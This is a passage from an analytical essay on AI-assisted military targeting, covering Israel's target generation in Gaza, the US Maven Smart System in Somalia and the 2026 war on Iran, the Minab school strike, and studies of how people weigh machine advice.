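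These ratios are rough because ground fighting and artillery also killed people in 2014 and 2023, and a single target may be one man or a twelve-storey building. The bombing later slowed. OPB reported that Israel had struck over 22,000 targets by mid-December 2023, about 7,000 more than five weeks earlier, in a period that included a week's truce. The killing continued, and by February 2026 Gaza's Health Ministry had recorded more than 72,000 deaths.

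### What else changed in October 2023

On 7 October 2023 Hamas and other groups killed about 1,200 people in southern Israel and kidnapped about 240. Israel's earlier operations in Gaza had mostly been short campaigns to stop rocket fire, but the government now announced that it would destroy Hamas. Two days later the army's spokesman said the emphasis was "on damage and not on accuracy".

The army also loosened its rules, according to the officers. Target files on homes already included an estimate of how many civilians an attack would kill. Under an order the officers called "Collateral Damage 5", they could attack every target whose estimate was five or fewer. A security official who had worked on earlier operations recalled that a house with an estimate of five used to be approved only if a senior commander lived there. He understood that in the new war, officers could mark the home of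 any Hamas fighter.

Abraham's sources reported even higher thresholds of 15 to 20 civilian deaths for a low-ranking fighter and more than 100 for a senior commander. By comparison, American commanders fighting the Islamic State could accept up to ten civilian deaths in some areas. The IDF answers that its procedures require a separate assessment for each strike and do not allow strikes by category.

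Warnings became less common too. In earlier operations the army had hit power targets only after emptying them, which took two or three hours of phone calls, warning missiles and drone checks. The air force's chief of staff confirmed that it no longer fired small warning shots at roofs "where there is an enemy". +972 Magazine found that Israel had destroyed at least two residential towers without warning while people were inside.

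The army also points to Hamas's conduct. Hamas had tens of thousands of fighters and had dug tunnels under homes and streets, and several of the magazine's own sources agreed that it deliberately endangered civilians. This helps explain why any large war in Gaza would have killed many people, but it explains less of the difference from 2014, when Hamas already fought from tunnels and populated areas.

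### The old supply of targets with the new permissions

An exchange in the Israeli cabinet suggests that the army was short of targets at the start of the war. About 48 hours in, the army's commander, Herzi Halevi, reported that the air force had struck 1,500 targets. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it was not 5,000, and Halevi replied that the army did not have that many approved targets. "I don't care about targets," Netanyahu answered, and told him to bring down buildings. Ben Daniel (2026) retells this account from the Israeli newspaper Yedioth Ahronoth in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*.

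The published figures are consistent with a shortage of targets. Israel attacked about 750 targets a day in the first two days and about 400 a day in the next three, though most air campaigns are heaviest at the start. The average stayed close to 400 a day for the following month. In 2014, the air force had run out of targets after three weeks at half that pace or less.

Ben Daniel, who regards the war as a genocide, argues that Israel's leaders already wanted mass killing and that AI gave them the means. He thinks that without AI the army could not have attacked on such a scale or presented the bombing as thousands of separate, legally defensible decisions. That claim depends on what the army would have done if its analysts had not produced enough target files. Halevi's answer implies that he still felt obliged to have approved targets. If he had kept to that, a shortage of files would have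 slowed the bombing.

Yet the army could get approved targets without advanced software. Of the 2,687 targets it bombed in the first five days, 1,329 were power targets. A target file on a tower block has to show only some connection with Hamas, and a former intelligence official said that an officer who wanted to find one could do so for every building in Gaza. Officers described looking for high-rises in which half a floor could be linked to Hamas. If Israel had had the new permissions but only the old supply of targets, it would probably have destroyed even more buildings of this kind, and the destruction in the early weeks might have been nearly as great.

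The campaign against junior fighters in their homes would have been much harder to carry out. The Jerusalem Post reported that the directorate had cut the time needed to connect the evidence against a new target from 24 hours to three minutes. If both figures mean working time, 200 analysts on twelve-hour shifts would have needed

$\frac{37{,}000 \times 24}{200 \times 12} = 370 \text{ days}$

to process 37,000 names by hand, and less than one day with the software. An army could also have put 2,000 analysts on the job and finished in about five weeks, but the directorate's targeting course alone lasts three months. The 24 hours may also have included a good deal of waiting. The software's clearest effect was therefore to make it practical to attack thousands of low-ranking men one by one, often with their families around them.

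### The new supply of targets with the old permissions

If Israel had struck targets at its 2014 pace over the 35 days to 10 November 2023, but with the 2023 number of deaths per target, a simple first estimate is that about 2,700 to 3,200 people would have died. At the 2023 pace, but with the 2014 number of deaths per target, the estimate is about 5,400 to 6,400. Both are far below the actual toll of 11,100, and the faster pace appears to matter more than the rise in deaths per target.

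This estimate overstates the software's effect, because the old rules would also have reduced the number of strikes. Analysts could have produced thousands of files on junior fighters' homes, but commanders would have rejected most of them. In the model, approval would have replaced the supply of targets as the limit on strikes. Israel would have found more rocket launchers, weapons stores and tunnels than in earlier wars and could have kept bombing for longer, but it would not have reached 15,000 targets in five weeks without counting many more places as targets.

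Two real cases support this. In 2021 the army had the directorate but evacuated towers before bombing them and did not regularly attack junior fighters at home, and fewer people died per target than in 2014. The second case is Israel's campaign against Iranian forces and arms shipments in the north, including Syria. Kochavi said in 2022 that the directorate had greatly increased the number of targets it found, yet he described precise strikes every one to three weeks. Meanwhile, the army kept thousands of targets in Lebanon on file without attacking them, because the government did not want a war there at the time.

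The two changes partly depended on each other, however. The army could make little use of permission to attack every junior fighter if it couldn't find them, or of a list of 37,000 names if it could attack only commanders. The Jerusalem Post's account of the search for a man near a green and orange wall dates from before October 2023. Because such men had become easy to find, the army had started to treat them as worth finding while its old casualty rules were still in force.

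## How American AI targeting works, and what followed in Somalia and Iran

Israel automated target generation because its air force kept running out of targets. The American military turned to automation because its drones over Iraq and Afghanistan recorded far more video than its analysts could watch, and some of the footage was never reviewed. In 2017 the Pentagon set up Project Maven to have software search the video first. Google was an early partner but pulled out in 2018 after more than 3,000 of its employees signed a letter of protest, according to *AI at war* (Pigman, 2026). Palantir, a data-analysis company, took its place.

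The programme's main product is the Maven Smart System, a decision-support system that puts intelligence from many sources on one map. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, draws on Palantir's documents, public demonstrations and Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* to explain how the system works. It had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. Palantir says the number doubles every six months, which would make it about 80,000 by May 2026.

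### From a drone picture to a strike order

Suppose an enemy crew parks a missile launcher beside a desert road. A drone's camera, a radar satellite or a listening post may pick up some trace of it. In 2024 the version of Maven at CENTCOM, the American command for the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources. Analysts used to consult many of these on separate machines, and sometimes worked from printouts.

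Computer-vision models then search the images. Engineers train these models on large numbers of pictures until they recognise similar objects in new ones. When a model finds a shape that resembles a launcher, a yellow box appears around it on the analyst's screen. Manson reports that the first generation of models detected objects with less than 30 percent accuracy in unfamiliar terrain, and at times less than 10 percent.

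An analyst confirms or corrects the label. Even if the label is correct, the launcher must still pass the other checks in the targeting cycle before it becomes a target. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* lists estimating harm among the tasks that AI tools now assist. It also stresses that no algorithm simply turns all the raw data into a finished, approved target.

Once an officer selects the launcher, the software lists the aircraft and missile units within reach and compares them by distance, fuel and time to strike. It can also propose a weapon and a line of attack (Klare 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). The officer chooses an option, orders the strike from the same screen and watches the result. The software then reviews the damage reports and draws up a new target list within minutes. In 1991, planners had reason to bomb the same places twice because damage reports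 were slow, so this last step could prevent some strikes as well as lead to others.

The system gained language models in late 2024, when Palantir connected it to Anthropic's Claude. An officer can now ask in ordinary English for a list of radar stations or senior commanders, ranked by importance. A former technology chief of the programme told Manson that the models also look for patterns across thousands of detections and suggest courses of action. Another tool handles the paperwork for sharing secret intelligence with allies, which could shorten one of the delays that analysis alone does not reduce. Anthropic has since fallen out with the Pentagon. In June 2026 a senior Pentagon official said the military had also used Grok, a model from Elon Musk's xAI, in the attacks on Iran, according to Cumhuriyet's *ABD ordusunun İran saldırılarında Grok kullandığı iddia edildi* (2026).

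A raid in Syria in October 2019 shows how a detection can lead to an attack that would not otherwise have happened. American special forces were attacking the compound of the Islamic State's leader, Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, and most of their cameras were pointed at it. Maven's software detected a vehicle nearby that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in a strike. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, identifies the men inside as farm labourers on their way home. Two died and the third, Barakat, lost an arm. The American military rejected Barakat's account and never released the results of a second review.

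### How much labour the system saves

The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps held a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon in 2023 and 2024. According to an assessment quoted by CSIS, about 20 people using Maven in these exercises matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had more than 2,000 staff. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth said the small team had outperformed the large one, according to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026). At the time, he headed the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which produced Maven's computer-vision models, so he was praising his own agency's work.

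The figure compares an exercise with a war, and the two headcounts may not cover the same jobs, so it doesn't establish that each person in the exercise did the work of a hundred. According to Smith's history, 25 people developed more than 3,000 targets of opportunity in three weeks during the same invasion, without Maven. The count of 2,000 therefore probably includes many people who collected and passed on intelligence. The 20 people in the exercise also relied on others to run the sensors and train the models.

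Two more figures come from an anonymous official at Whitworth's agency, who told Manson that computer vision had made targeting ten times faster and that language models added a fivefold gain. If the gains multiply, the total is fiftyfold. We can check whether this is plausible with a remark by Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven. He said in March 2026 that staffs used to spend 97 percent of their time collecting data and only 3 percent analysing it. If software makes the collecting $k$ times faster and leaves the analysis alone, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

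$\frac{1}{0.03 + 0.97/k}$

On Cukor's figures, a tenfold gain requires collection to become about 14 times faster, which is easy to believe when one screen replaces eight or nine separate systems. Even instant collection would make the whole job only 33 times faster, so a fiftyfold gain would require software to do some of the analysis too. His percentages were surely rough, and all these claims concern the work of the targeting staff, not how quickly a lawyer or a general responds.

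Whitworth also said Maven could make 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, "choosing and dismissing targets on the battlefield". The rate includes rejected candidates, and he did not say how many hours a staff could sustain it. Over a full day, a force working at that rate would make 24,000 decisions, many times the number of targets any modern air force has struck in a day.

### Somalia before and after Maven

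Somalia was one of the first places where the American military used Maven. The military trained the earliest models on thousands of hours of drone video from the country. In December 2017, according to Manson, the software arrived at Baledogle, an airbase where American special forces were helping to fight the Islamist group al-Shabaab. Colin Carroll, who was in charge of integrating Maven into operations, told her that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known wars.

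Airwars compared the two years before that date with the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the results, which let us calculate the deaths per strike.

| | Two years before | Two years after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to American forces | 64 | 153 | 2.4 times |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 | 3.2 times |
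| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 | 1.3 times |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 | at least 1.4 times |

If deaths per strike had stayed at the earlier level, 153 strikes would have killed

$153 \times \frac{25}{64} \approx 60$

civilians. The larger number of strikes therefore explains 35 of the 54 extra deaths, and the higher toll per strike explains the other 19. We could also do the sum in the opposite order. At the later toll per strike, the original 64 strikes would have killed 33 people, 8 more than they did, which leaves 46 extra deaths to the increase in strikes. Either way, the number of strikes accounts for most of the rise, somewhere between two thirds and five sixths.

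American forces would have had to cut deaths per strike to 0.16, less than half the earlier figure, to keep the toll at 25 over 153 strikes. Palantir told Airwars and the news site The Intercept, which jointly published the investigation, that Maven's technology was critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war". Shabibi found no evidence from Somalia that the technology had reduced harm.

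The increase in deaths per strike is the weaker of the two findings. About 9 strikes harmed civilians in the first period and a little over 30 in the second, so few that the difference in rates could be due to chance. The strikes that harmed civilians killed between two and three people on average in both periods, so they became more common but not deadlier. Airwars counts only the deaths it can document, and it may have missed more in one period than in the other.

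### The rules that changed first

In March 2017, nine months before Maven reached Baledogle, President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". The Intercept (2020) reported that this removed an Obama-era rule that required commanders to have near certainty that a strike would not kill or injure civilians. They had also needed near certainty that the intended target was there. Under the old rules, a person had to pose a threat to the United States to be targeted. After the change, according to The Nation's *Death From Above*, the military could attack anyone it judged to be a member of al-Shabaab. Fewer agencies had to vet a strike, and lower-ranking officers could approve one.

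In the model's terms, the new rules meant that more people counted as targets, staffs could verify more targets and superiors would approve more strikes. Each change could have led to more strikes without any software. The weaker standard of certainty could also explain why a larger share of strikes harmed civilians. Shabibi names the looser rules and the wider use of private contractors as contributing causes.

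The timing also points to the rules. Purkiss (2018), writing for the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, counted at least 161 American strikes in Yemen and Somalia during Trump's first year in office, more than three times as many as the year before. Maven was in Somalia for only the last few weeks of that year. The new rules also applied for about nine of the 24 months that Airwars counts as "before", so that period includes part of their effect. Comparing the periods before and after March 2017 would probably show a sharper rise.

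Later events in Somalia are a better test, because the rules tightened again while the software kept improving. Long War Journal's *Trump admin ups the tempo of airstrikes against jihadist groups in Somalia* (2025) counts at least 185 strikes in Trump's first term, or about 46 a year. The Biden administration kept close control over operations and carried out 19 strikes in 2023 and 10 in 2024. Trump lifted the restrictions when he returned to office. *US Africa Command Says It Has Launched 68 Airstrikes in Somalia* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that American forces carried out 124 strikes in 2025. They had carried out at least 104 more by the end of November 2026.

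Maven was far more capable in 2024 than in 2018, yet American forces struck much less often. This is strong evidence that approval set the limit on strikes under Biden, and that generating targets faster adds few strikes while political leaders tightly control approval.

Software may still increase the number of strikes when the rules are already permissive. The 124 American strikes in Somalia in 2025 were nearly three times the yearly average of Trump's first term, though the rules were permissive in both periods. Better software may have supplied some of the extra targets, but American aircraft were also supporting Somali troops in heavy fighting and attacking the local branch of the Islamic State. Nobody can extend the comparison of deaths per strike using official figures, because US Africa Command stopped publishing casualty estimates in 2025, as DeCamp reports in *US Has Launched at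 Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (2026).

### The pace of the air war on Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. At a briefing two days later, General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said American forces had struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Iran Watch's *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs* (2026) has the transcript. CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks* reports that Israel struck over 750 targets on the same day, though the Israeli army announced 500.

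American officials then published running totals, which let us calculate how the pace changed. The count at 100 hours comes from Admiral Brad Cooper of CENTCOM, quoted in CSIS's *$3.7 Billion*, and the count for day 10 comes from Mobility Engineering Technology's *Central Command Claims Strikes on 5,000 Targets in Operation Epic Fury*. The last three counts come from CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet The First 13 Days* (2026) and its updates of 28 March and 6 April.

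| Time since the start | American targets struck | Average per day since the previous count |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | over 1,000 | about 1,000 |
| 100 hours | nearly 2,000 | about 320 |
| 10 days | over 5,000 | about 510 |
| 13 days | about 6,000 | about 330 |
| 29 days | over 11,000 | about 310 |
| 38 days | over 13,000 | about 220 |

CSIS estimated after three weeks that the pace had settled at 300 to 500 targets a day. Based on the official totals, the pace was near the bottom of that range, and lower still in April. The average over the 38 days was about 340 a day. These daily averages are approximate because the totals are rounded.

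The peak between days 4 and 10 came because American and Israeli aircraft had destroyed enough of Iran's air defences to fly over much of the country with plentiful short-range bombs. It had little to do with finding targets. After the peak, according to CSIS, aircraft needed maintenance and crews needed rest. CSIS also thought it likely that CENTCOM was adding new targets more slowly because it had used up its original list, but gave no figures to support this.

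The rules probably changed along with the technology in this war too. Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, told reporters at the briefing with Caine that American forces were fighting with "maximum authorities" and "no stupid rules of engagement". He was speaking for effect, and the actual rules are secret. If commanders had more freedom than in earlier wars, both that freedom and the software help explain the pace of the strikes.

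Nearly nine months after the war's fast opening, Iran was still attacking American forces in the region and the Strait of Hormuz was effectively closed, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that militaries use these systems mainly to generate as many valuable targets as possible. The systems do not address whether more strikes lead to victory. So far, the war in Iran does not support the argument that rapid bombing saves lives by ending a war sooner.

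### Targets from before the war and targets from during it

CENTCOM began with a long-standing target list. Caine called the opening attack the culmination of "months, and in some cases, years of deliberate planning" against these targets. Some of the files were out of date, and American missiles hit a school in the town of Minab on the first day.

The later weeks are better evidence than the first day of how quickly staffs could find new targets. On 8 April Caine said that more than 4,000 of the 13,000 targets had been dynamic, meaning they emerged in real time, according to IANS's *13,000 strikes, 13 US troops killed in war with Iran*. That is about 105 a day over the campaign. Hegseth reported 200 dynamic strikes in one night at the end of March, and Caine said that control of the air was letting his forces turn to mobile targets such as missile launchers.

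In 2003, staffs developed more than 140 targets of opportunity a day by hand, so an average of 105 is within human capacity. But Iraq's army was moving in the open, which made it easier to find than launchers hidden in tunnels.

The other 9,000 targets did not all come from the pre-war list, because staffs also prepare planned attacks while a war is going on. Suppose the original list ran out around day 10, after some 5,000 targets. American staffs would then have produced about 8,000 more in the next 28 days:

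$\frac{8{,}000}{28} \approx 290 \text{ targets a day}$

This would be about twice the 150 a day that Israel's targeting directorate reported in Gaza, and a strong sign that the software mattered. But if the list held 9,000 targets, only the 4,000 dynamic strikes were on new ones. CENTCOM has not said how long the list was. Some of the 13,000 may also be repeat attacks on the same places.

### Israel's target bank for Iran

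Israel fought Iran for 12 days in June 2025 and attacked 900 targets, or 75 a day. Its military intelligence staff expected another war and began preparing for it immediately. ynet's *This is how the IDF's 'target bank' was built for Iran*, which relies on an unnamed military source, describes hundreds of people in specialised teams. One team might look for senior commanders and another for missile stockpiles. In less than a year the number of targets grew by hundreds of percent.

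Part of the growth came from choosing more kinds of targets. The source said that Israel had not been interested in Iran's government institutions or internal security forces in June 2025, but included them this time to break the state's ability to function. Iran had also moved headquarters, missiles and senior officials, so the teams had to find many old targets again. The source credited extra staff and continuous work, and did not mention AI. The army had already been using the Gospel for years, so its introduction cannot explain the increase between June 2025 and February 2026.

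Almost everything Israel hit in the first days came from this bank. By 8 March it had also hit dozens of places that were not in the bank when the war began, after surveillance aircraft over Tehran spotted them. Airwars' *Record pace of strikes in Iran bombing campaign* (2026) estimates that Israel hit around 2,000 targets in the first four days alone, so these additions were probably less than 5 percent of the targets it hit.

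The target bank may also have helped to start the war. Before the attack, Israel's head of military intelligence went to the United States and showed its agencies what the source called an unprecedented range of targets. The source said the visit made the Americans confident that Israel could carry out the campaign and helped persuade them to join it. An intelligence officer has reasons to exaggerate his directorate's influence, and Washington had other reasons for going to war. But if he is right, a large stock of targets can affect whether a government fights as well as how hard.

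### Was the first day a tenfold advance?

CSIS's explainer on Maven describes the first day's 1,000 targets as a tenfold increase over what was possible before the system existed. It does not name the earlier campaign used for comparison, but the most likely candidates are the two American wars with Iraq.

| Campaign | Published figure | What it counts | Iran's first day, by comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
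| Iraq, opening attacks of 1991 | 150 | Separate targets | 6.7 times as many |
| Iraq, 1991, daily average | about 960 | Strikes | about the same |
| Iraq, first 24 hours of 2003 | none | Scale of firepower | about double, according to the US military |
| Lebanon, first day of Israel's escalation in 2024 | 1,600 | Targets | fewer |
| Iran, first 24 hours of 2026 | over 1,000 | American targets | – |

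None of these comparisons gives a factor of ten, and the largest one is the least reliable. A planner might list an airfield with a runway, a fuel store and ten aircraft shelters as one target with 12 aim points, or list each shelter separately. Six aircraft might attack it in one night and return the next day for whatever is still standing. The first night's raid could therefore count as 1 target, 6 sorties or 12 aim points. If the 150 targets of 1991 were whole airfields and the 1,000 targets of 2026 were single buildings, most of the difference comes from how they were counted.

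The American targets in Iran seem to have been small, judging by the military's figures. Cooper said his forces had struck nearly 2,000 targets with "more than 2,000 munitions", or little more than one per target, compared with about 1.5 in the first month of the 2003 war. But Caine had said two days into the Iran war that American forces had delivered tens of thousands of pieces of ordnance, so the two officers cannot have been counting the same things.

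Sources disagree even on the number of flights. CENTCOM reported over 11,000 combat flights by day 29, while Chomsky's *Operation Epic Fury* gives a White House total of just over 10,200 air sorties by day 38. Comparisons with older wars could easily contain larger errors, because the definitions differ more. For the 2003 invasion, Airwars lists 18,695 American strike sorties. If American aircraft flew all of them in the 43 days before President Bush declared an end to major combat, the average was about 435 a day. Converting that into a number of targets requires knowing how many targets each aircraft attacked and how many aircraft returned without dropping their bombs.

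RUSI makes a narrower claim that is easier to defend, that the pace in Iran is unprecedented for American precision strikes. Most of the bombs in 1991 were unguided, and many fell on troops in open desert, where pilots did not need a file on each target. In 2003, 68 percent of the weapons in the first month were guided. Preparing exact coordinates for 1,000 targets takes much more work than sending pilots to search a square of desert. Maven could well have made this preparation faster, and RUSI thinks it did.

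Israel's attack on Lebanon in September 2024 shows how large a first-day peak a target bank alone can produce. The Israeli army had collected thousands of targets there over many years. It announced 1,600 targets on the first day and about 280 per day later that week, a drop of more than 80 percent. The American pace in Iran fell by about two thirds after the first day, though it later recovered.

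### The records that would show what AI added

Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026) repeats a Washington Post finding that AI was partly responsible for the 1,000 targets of the first day. Nobody outside the military can tell how large a part AI played. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to discuss Maven's wartime performance with Pigman. Foreign Policy In Focus' *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* reports that the system supported almost all of some 13,500 American strikes, but this doesn't show how much AI contributed either. "Supported" could mean anything from finding the target to displaying it on a map, and if nearly every target passes through the same software, there is no group of strikes without it for comparison.

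To separate the software's effect from that of the other factors, an investigator would need a record of who or what first proposed each target, when, and how many staff hours its file took. The dates would distinguish targets banked before the war from those produced during it. The investigator would also need to know how many candidates analysts rejected, and how many files were waiting for verification, approval or weapons on each day of the war.

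The best evidence would come from comparing two headquarters under the same rules, one with the software and one without. The military introduced Maven in different places at different times, so it may have accidentally created something close to this comparison. In Somalia, however, the rules also changed, so the comparison can't isolate the software's effect. Comparing civilian deaths would also require independent investigations of the strikes, because a file that looks complete may still describe the wrong building.

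At least some of this information does not seem to exist. In February 2024 American aircraft attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, and CENTCOM's chief technology officer said machine learning had helped to identify them. One of the strikes killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student in Iraq. When Airwars and The Independent asked about his death, a military spokesperson first said there was no indication that anyone had used AI in the targeting. The spokesperson then said CENTCOM had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was among those its technology officer had described.

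The gap would not be hard to close. Whitworth's agency uses AI so routinely that it has designed a standard notice for AI-generated intelligence products. If CENTCOM copied that notice into the record of each strike, it could at least answer the question about al-Rawi.

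## Whether human checking can keep pace

American forces struck more than 1,000 targets on the first day of the war on Iran. If their staffs had verified every target on that same day, they would have had to finish one every 86 seconds:

$\frac{24 \times 3{,}600}{1{,}000} \approx 86 \text{ seconds}$

A single reviewer would have to finish a check every 86 seconds to keep pace. Each check can take longer if several people work in parallel, so 20 reviewers would have about 29 minutes per target and 200 would have almost five hours. To keep 200 on duty around the clock in eight-hour shifts, a headquarters would need 600 reviewers.

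The time available also depends on how much work the staff did beforehand. Suppose they verified 900 of the 1,000 targets before the war and need only five minutes to confirm that each is unchanged, while the other 100 are new and take four hours each. The day's checking then takes 475 hours, which requires 20 people on duty around the clock. If all 1,000 targets were new, it would require 167. A very fast first day can therefore still include careful verification, as long as five minutes is enough to spot a change.

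A target bank also needs checking for as long as it exists. The American method for estimating harm to civilians allowed images up to 90 days old without a waiver. If a command applied the same limit to every file in a bank of 9,000 targets, it would have to re-check 100 a day in peacetime. At four hours each, this would keep 50 analysts busy every day. Software that doubles the size of the bank also doubles this work, unless it takes over some of the checking. A command that neglects these checks may not notice any problem until a war starts.

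### Twenty seconds in Gaza

In the first five weeks of the war in Gaza, Israel attacked about 429 targets a day, an average of one every 200 seconds. The Israeli officer who spoke to Abraham gave a figure for his own working time, about 20 seconds per name. At that speed, 26 people working one eight-hour day could check all 37,000 names that Lavender reportedly marked, so verification would have placed almost no limit on the number of strikes.

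*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) says that early reports of officers having only seconds to decide on a strike were probably wrong. Citing a Washington Post investigation, it attributes the way Israel used Lavender to the level of confidence its commanders chose to accept. The early reports and the paper may describe different steps, because an officer accepts a name before others locate the man's home, estimate how many people would die there and approve the strike. But the later steps protect a man listed by mistake only if someone checks again whether he is a fighter.

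An officer who checked mainly for the person's sex would have caught a woman whom the software had marked by mistake, but not a civilian man using a phone that had once belonged to a fighter. Reviewers can catch only the errors visible in the material they are given, however long they spend on it.

### The school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the war on Iran, at least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in the south of the country. Airwars (2026) has named 157 people who died, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger.

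A United Nations fact-finding mission on Iran examined satellite images, videos and munitions evidence, and concluded that a Tomahawk, an American cruise missile, had struck the school. The building "was the intended point of impact", the mission found, according to YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes* (2026). By June 2026 the United States had said only that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on a Revolutionary Guard base next door.

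American records described the building as an Iranian naval facility, according to The Decoder's summary of a Los Angeles Times report on what investigators found. The site originally belonged to the base, but satellite images examined by The New York Times (2026) show that the building was fenced off between 2013 and 2016, at least nine years before the missiles hit it. An American intelligence analyst flagged the changes in 2019, by which time the building was a school, so the records had been wrong for at least six years when the missiles hit.

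At least two checks seem to have failed. The analyst's note never reached the people who needed it, partly because the military's computer systems did not exchange the information. Before the war, senior officials also ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, and this contributed directly to the strike, according to three CNN sources cited in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). If they are right, the failure to re-check the file was a decision, not the result of a rushed first day.

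The check against the no-strike list probably failed as well. Either the school was missing from the list or nobody matched it to the building in the file. This is an inference, since no official has explained what the list contained.

The evidence about the file is also weaker than the evidence about the missile. The fence is visible in satellite images, but the evidence for the old classification, the 2019 note and the ignored warnings all comes from journalists' accounts of an unpublished inquiry or from anonymous sources. In October, Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) cited a Bloomberg report that the Pentagon had nearly finished its investigation months earlier. Hegseth's advisers had told staff that the report would be withheld until at least 3 November.

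The UN mission went further than the leaks and found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime. It called the failure to identify the school "beyond mere negligence" and concluded that the United States had acted recklessly. But Anzalone (2026) reports in *UN Report* that the mission relied on civil society organisations to explain how the mistake happened. They thought poor verification and outdated intelligence were the most likely causes. Their explanation agrees with the leaks, though neither is an official finding.

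### Why more time might not have saved the school

An officer who spent two hours on the file instead of 86 seconds would probably still have approved it if he had only the old description and old images. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* argues that the human reviewers had little reason to doubt that the area was military unless they compared current satellite pictures with older ones. A comparison would have shown new walls and a separate entrance. Public information also showed a school on the site. It is unclear whether anyone asked for such a comparison.

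NATO's much slower targeting process in 1999 did not prevent a similar mistake, the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. A slower process gives people more chances to correct a target's file, but it doesn't ensure that they have the information they need to do so.

The number of targets may still have mattered in Minab. A staff preparing thousands of targets has to choose which files to re-check, and a building that seemed to be part of a Revolutionary Guard naval base may not have looked doubtful enough. With a hundred targets, the staff could have re-checked them all. But the Guard's navy was a high priority for American planners, so a list of a hundred could easily have included the base with its old description.

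### What part AI played in the strike

In March, Central Command declined to say whether AI had a role in the Minab strike (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Semafor's sources blamed people. Bloomberg later reported that the Maven Smart System had recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said in October that AI had helped with the targeting but that he believed a person had made the final decision.

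These accounts are compatible, because "recommended" could mean several things. Maven may simply have retrieved an old entry from the target database, in which case the mistake predated the software. It may also have ranked the building highly, making an attack more likely. Or its image models may have misread recent pictures and labelled the school as a military building. The last seems least likely, because the records already listed the building as military, but we would need Maven's logs to know.

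If Maven passed on an old entry, it let people act on the existing error faster. Its image-recognition models could have helped catch the error only if someone had used them to recheck buildings already in the target bank.

Petraeus's remark also leaves open how much the decision-maker knew. An officer who reads an old description and presses a button has made the final decision without verifying the target. In September, witnesses told Congress that human approval might not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

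### Trusting the machine too much or too little

Many critics of AI targeting expect officers to approve whatever the software suggests. Psychologists use the term automation bias for the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its accuracy justifies. It can lead someone to accept a wrong recommendation, or to miss a danger because the system gave no warning. People can also show the opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, and reject a system's advice even when they have evidence that it is more reliable than the alternatives.

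Either tendency can kill civilians. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, trusted their own mistaken judgement instead.

Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler of Georgia Tech and Michael Gross of the University of Haifa tested for automation bias in an experiment and found no evidence of it. Participants decided whether to approve strikes using information from either human intelligence officers or a decision-support system. They were more willing to approve when the information came from the officers, especially if the strike would do a lot of harm to civilians. The difference disappeared when the researchers gave them more detailed information.

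Shereshevsky's summary does not give the number of participants or the size of the difference, and he warns against relying too much on a single study. Still, if people are wary of a bare recommendation but less wary when it comes with a full file, software that writes fuller files will meet less resistance. That is good if the details are true, but in Minab a long, well-organised file could still have wrongly described the target as a naval building.

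The experiment also compares two sources of advice, and we can't tell from it whether participants approved the right strikes from either one. They could have approved too many from both.

### Cadets and civilians identifying aircraft

Kahn and colleagues used a task with right and wrong answers. In May 2025 they surveyed 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, out of 529 invited. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022. To make the groups similar, they included only people aged 25 or younger who had attended university.

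Participants used the shape of the wings and tail to decide whether aircraft in pictures belonged to their own side or the enemy. After five practice rounds, they had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten aircraft, with some features partly or fully hidden. In most rounds, they then received advice from either an AI system or a human analyst. The researchers described the adviser as either thoroughly tested or still in testing, and chose at random whether the advice was correct. Participants could then keep or change their first answer.

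| | West Point cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 236 | 702 |
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Trials with AI advice used in the comparison | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to the AI's wrong answer | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Did not switch to the AI's correct answer | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Estimated chance of following wrong AI advice | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The percentages for switching and not switching appear to be shares of all the trials, including those in which the advice was correct. The estimates in the last row, which are about twice as high, come from a regression that uses only trials with wrong advice and adjusts for age, sex, practice scores and views on AI. On either measure, the cadets were less than half as likely as the public to follow the machine's wrong advice.

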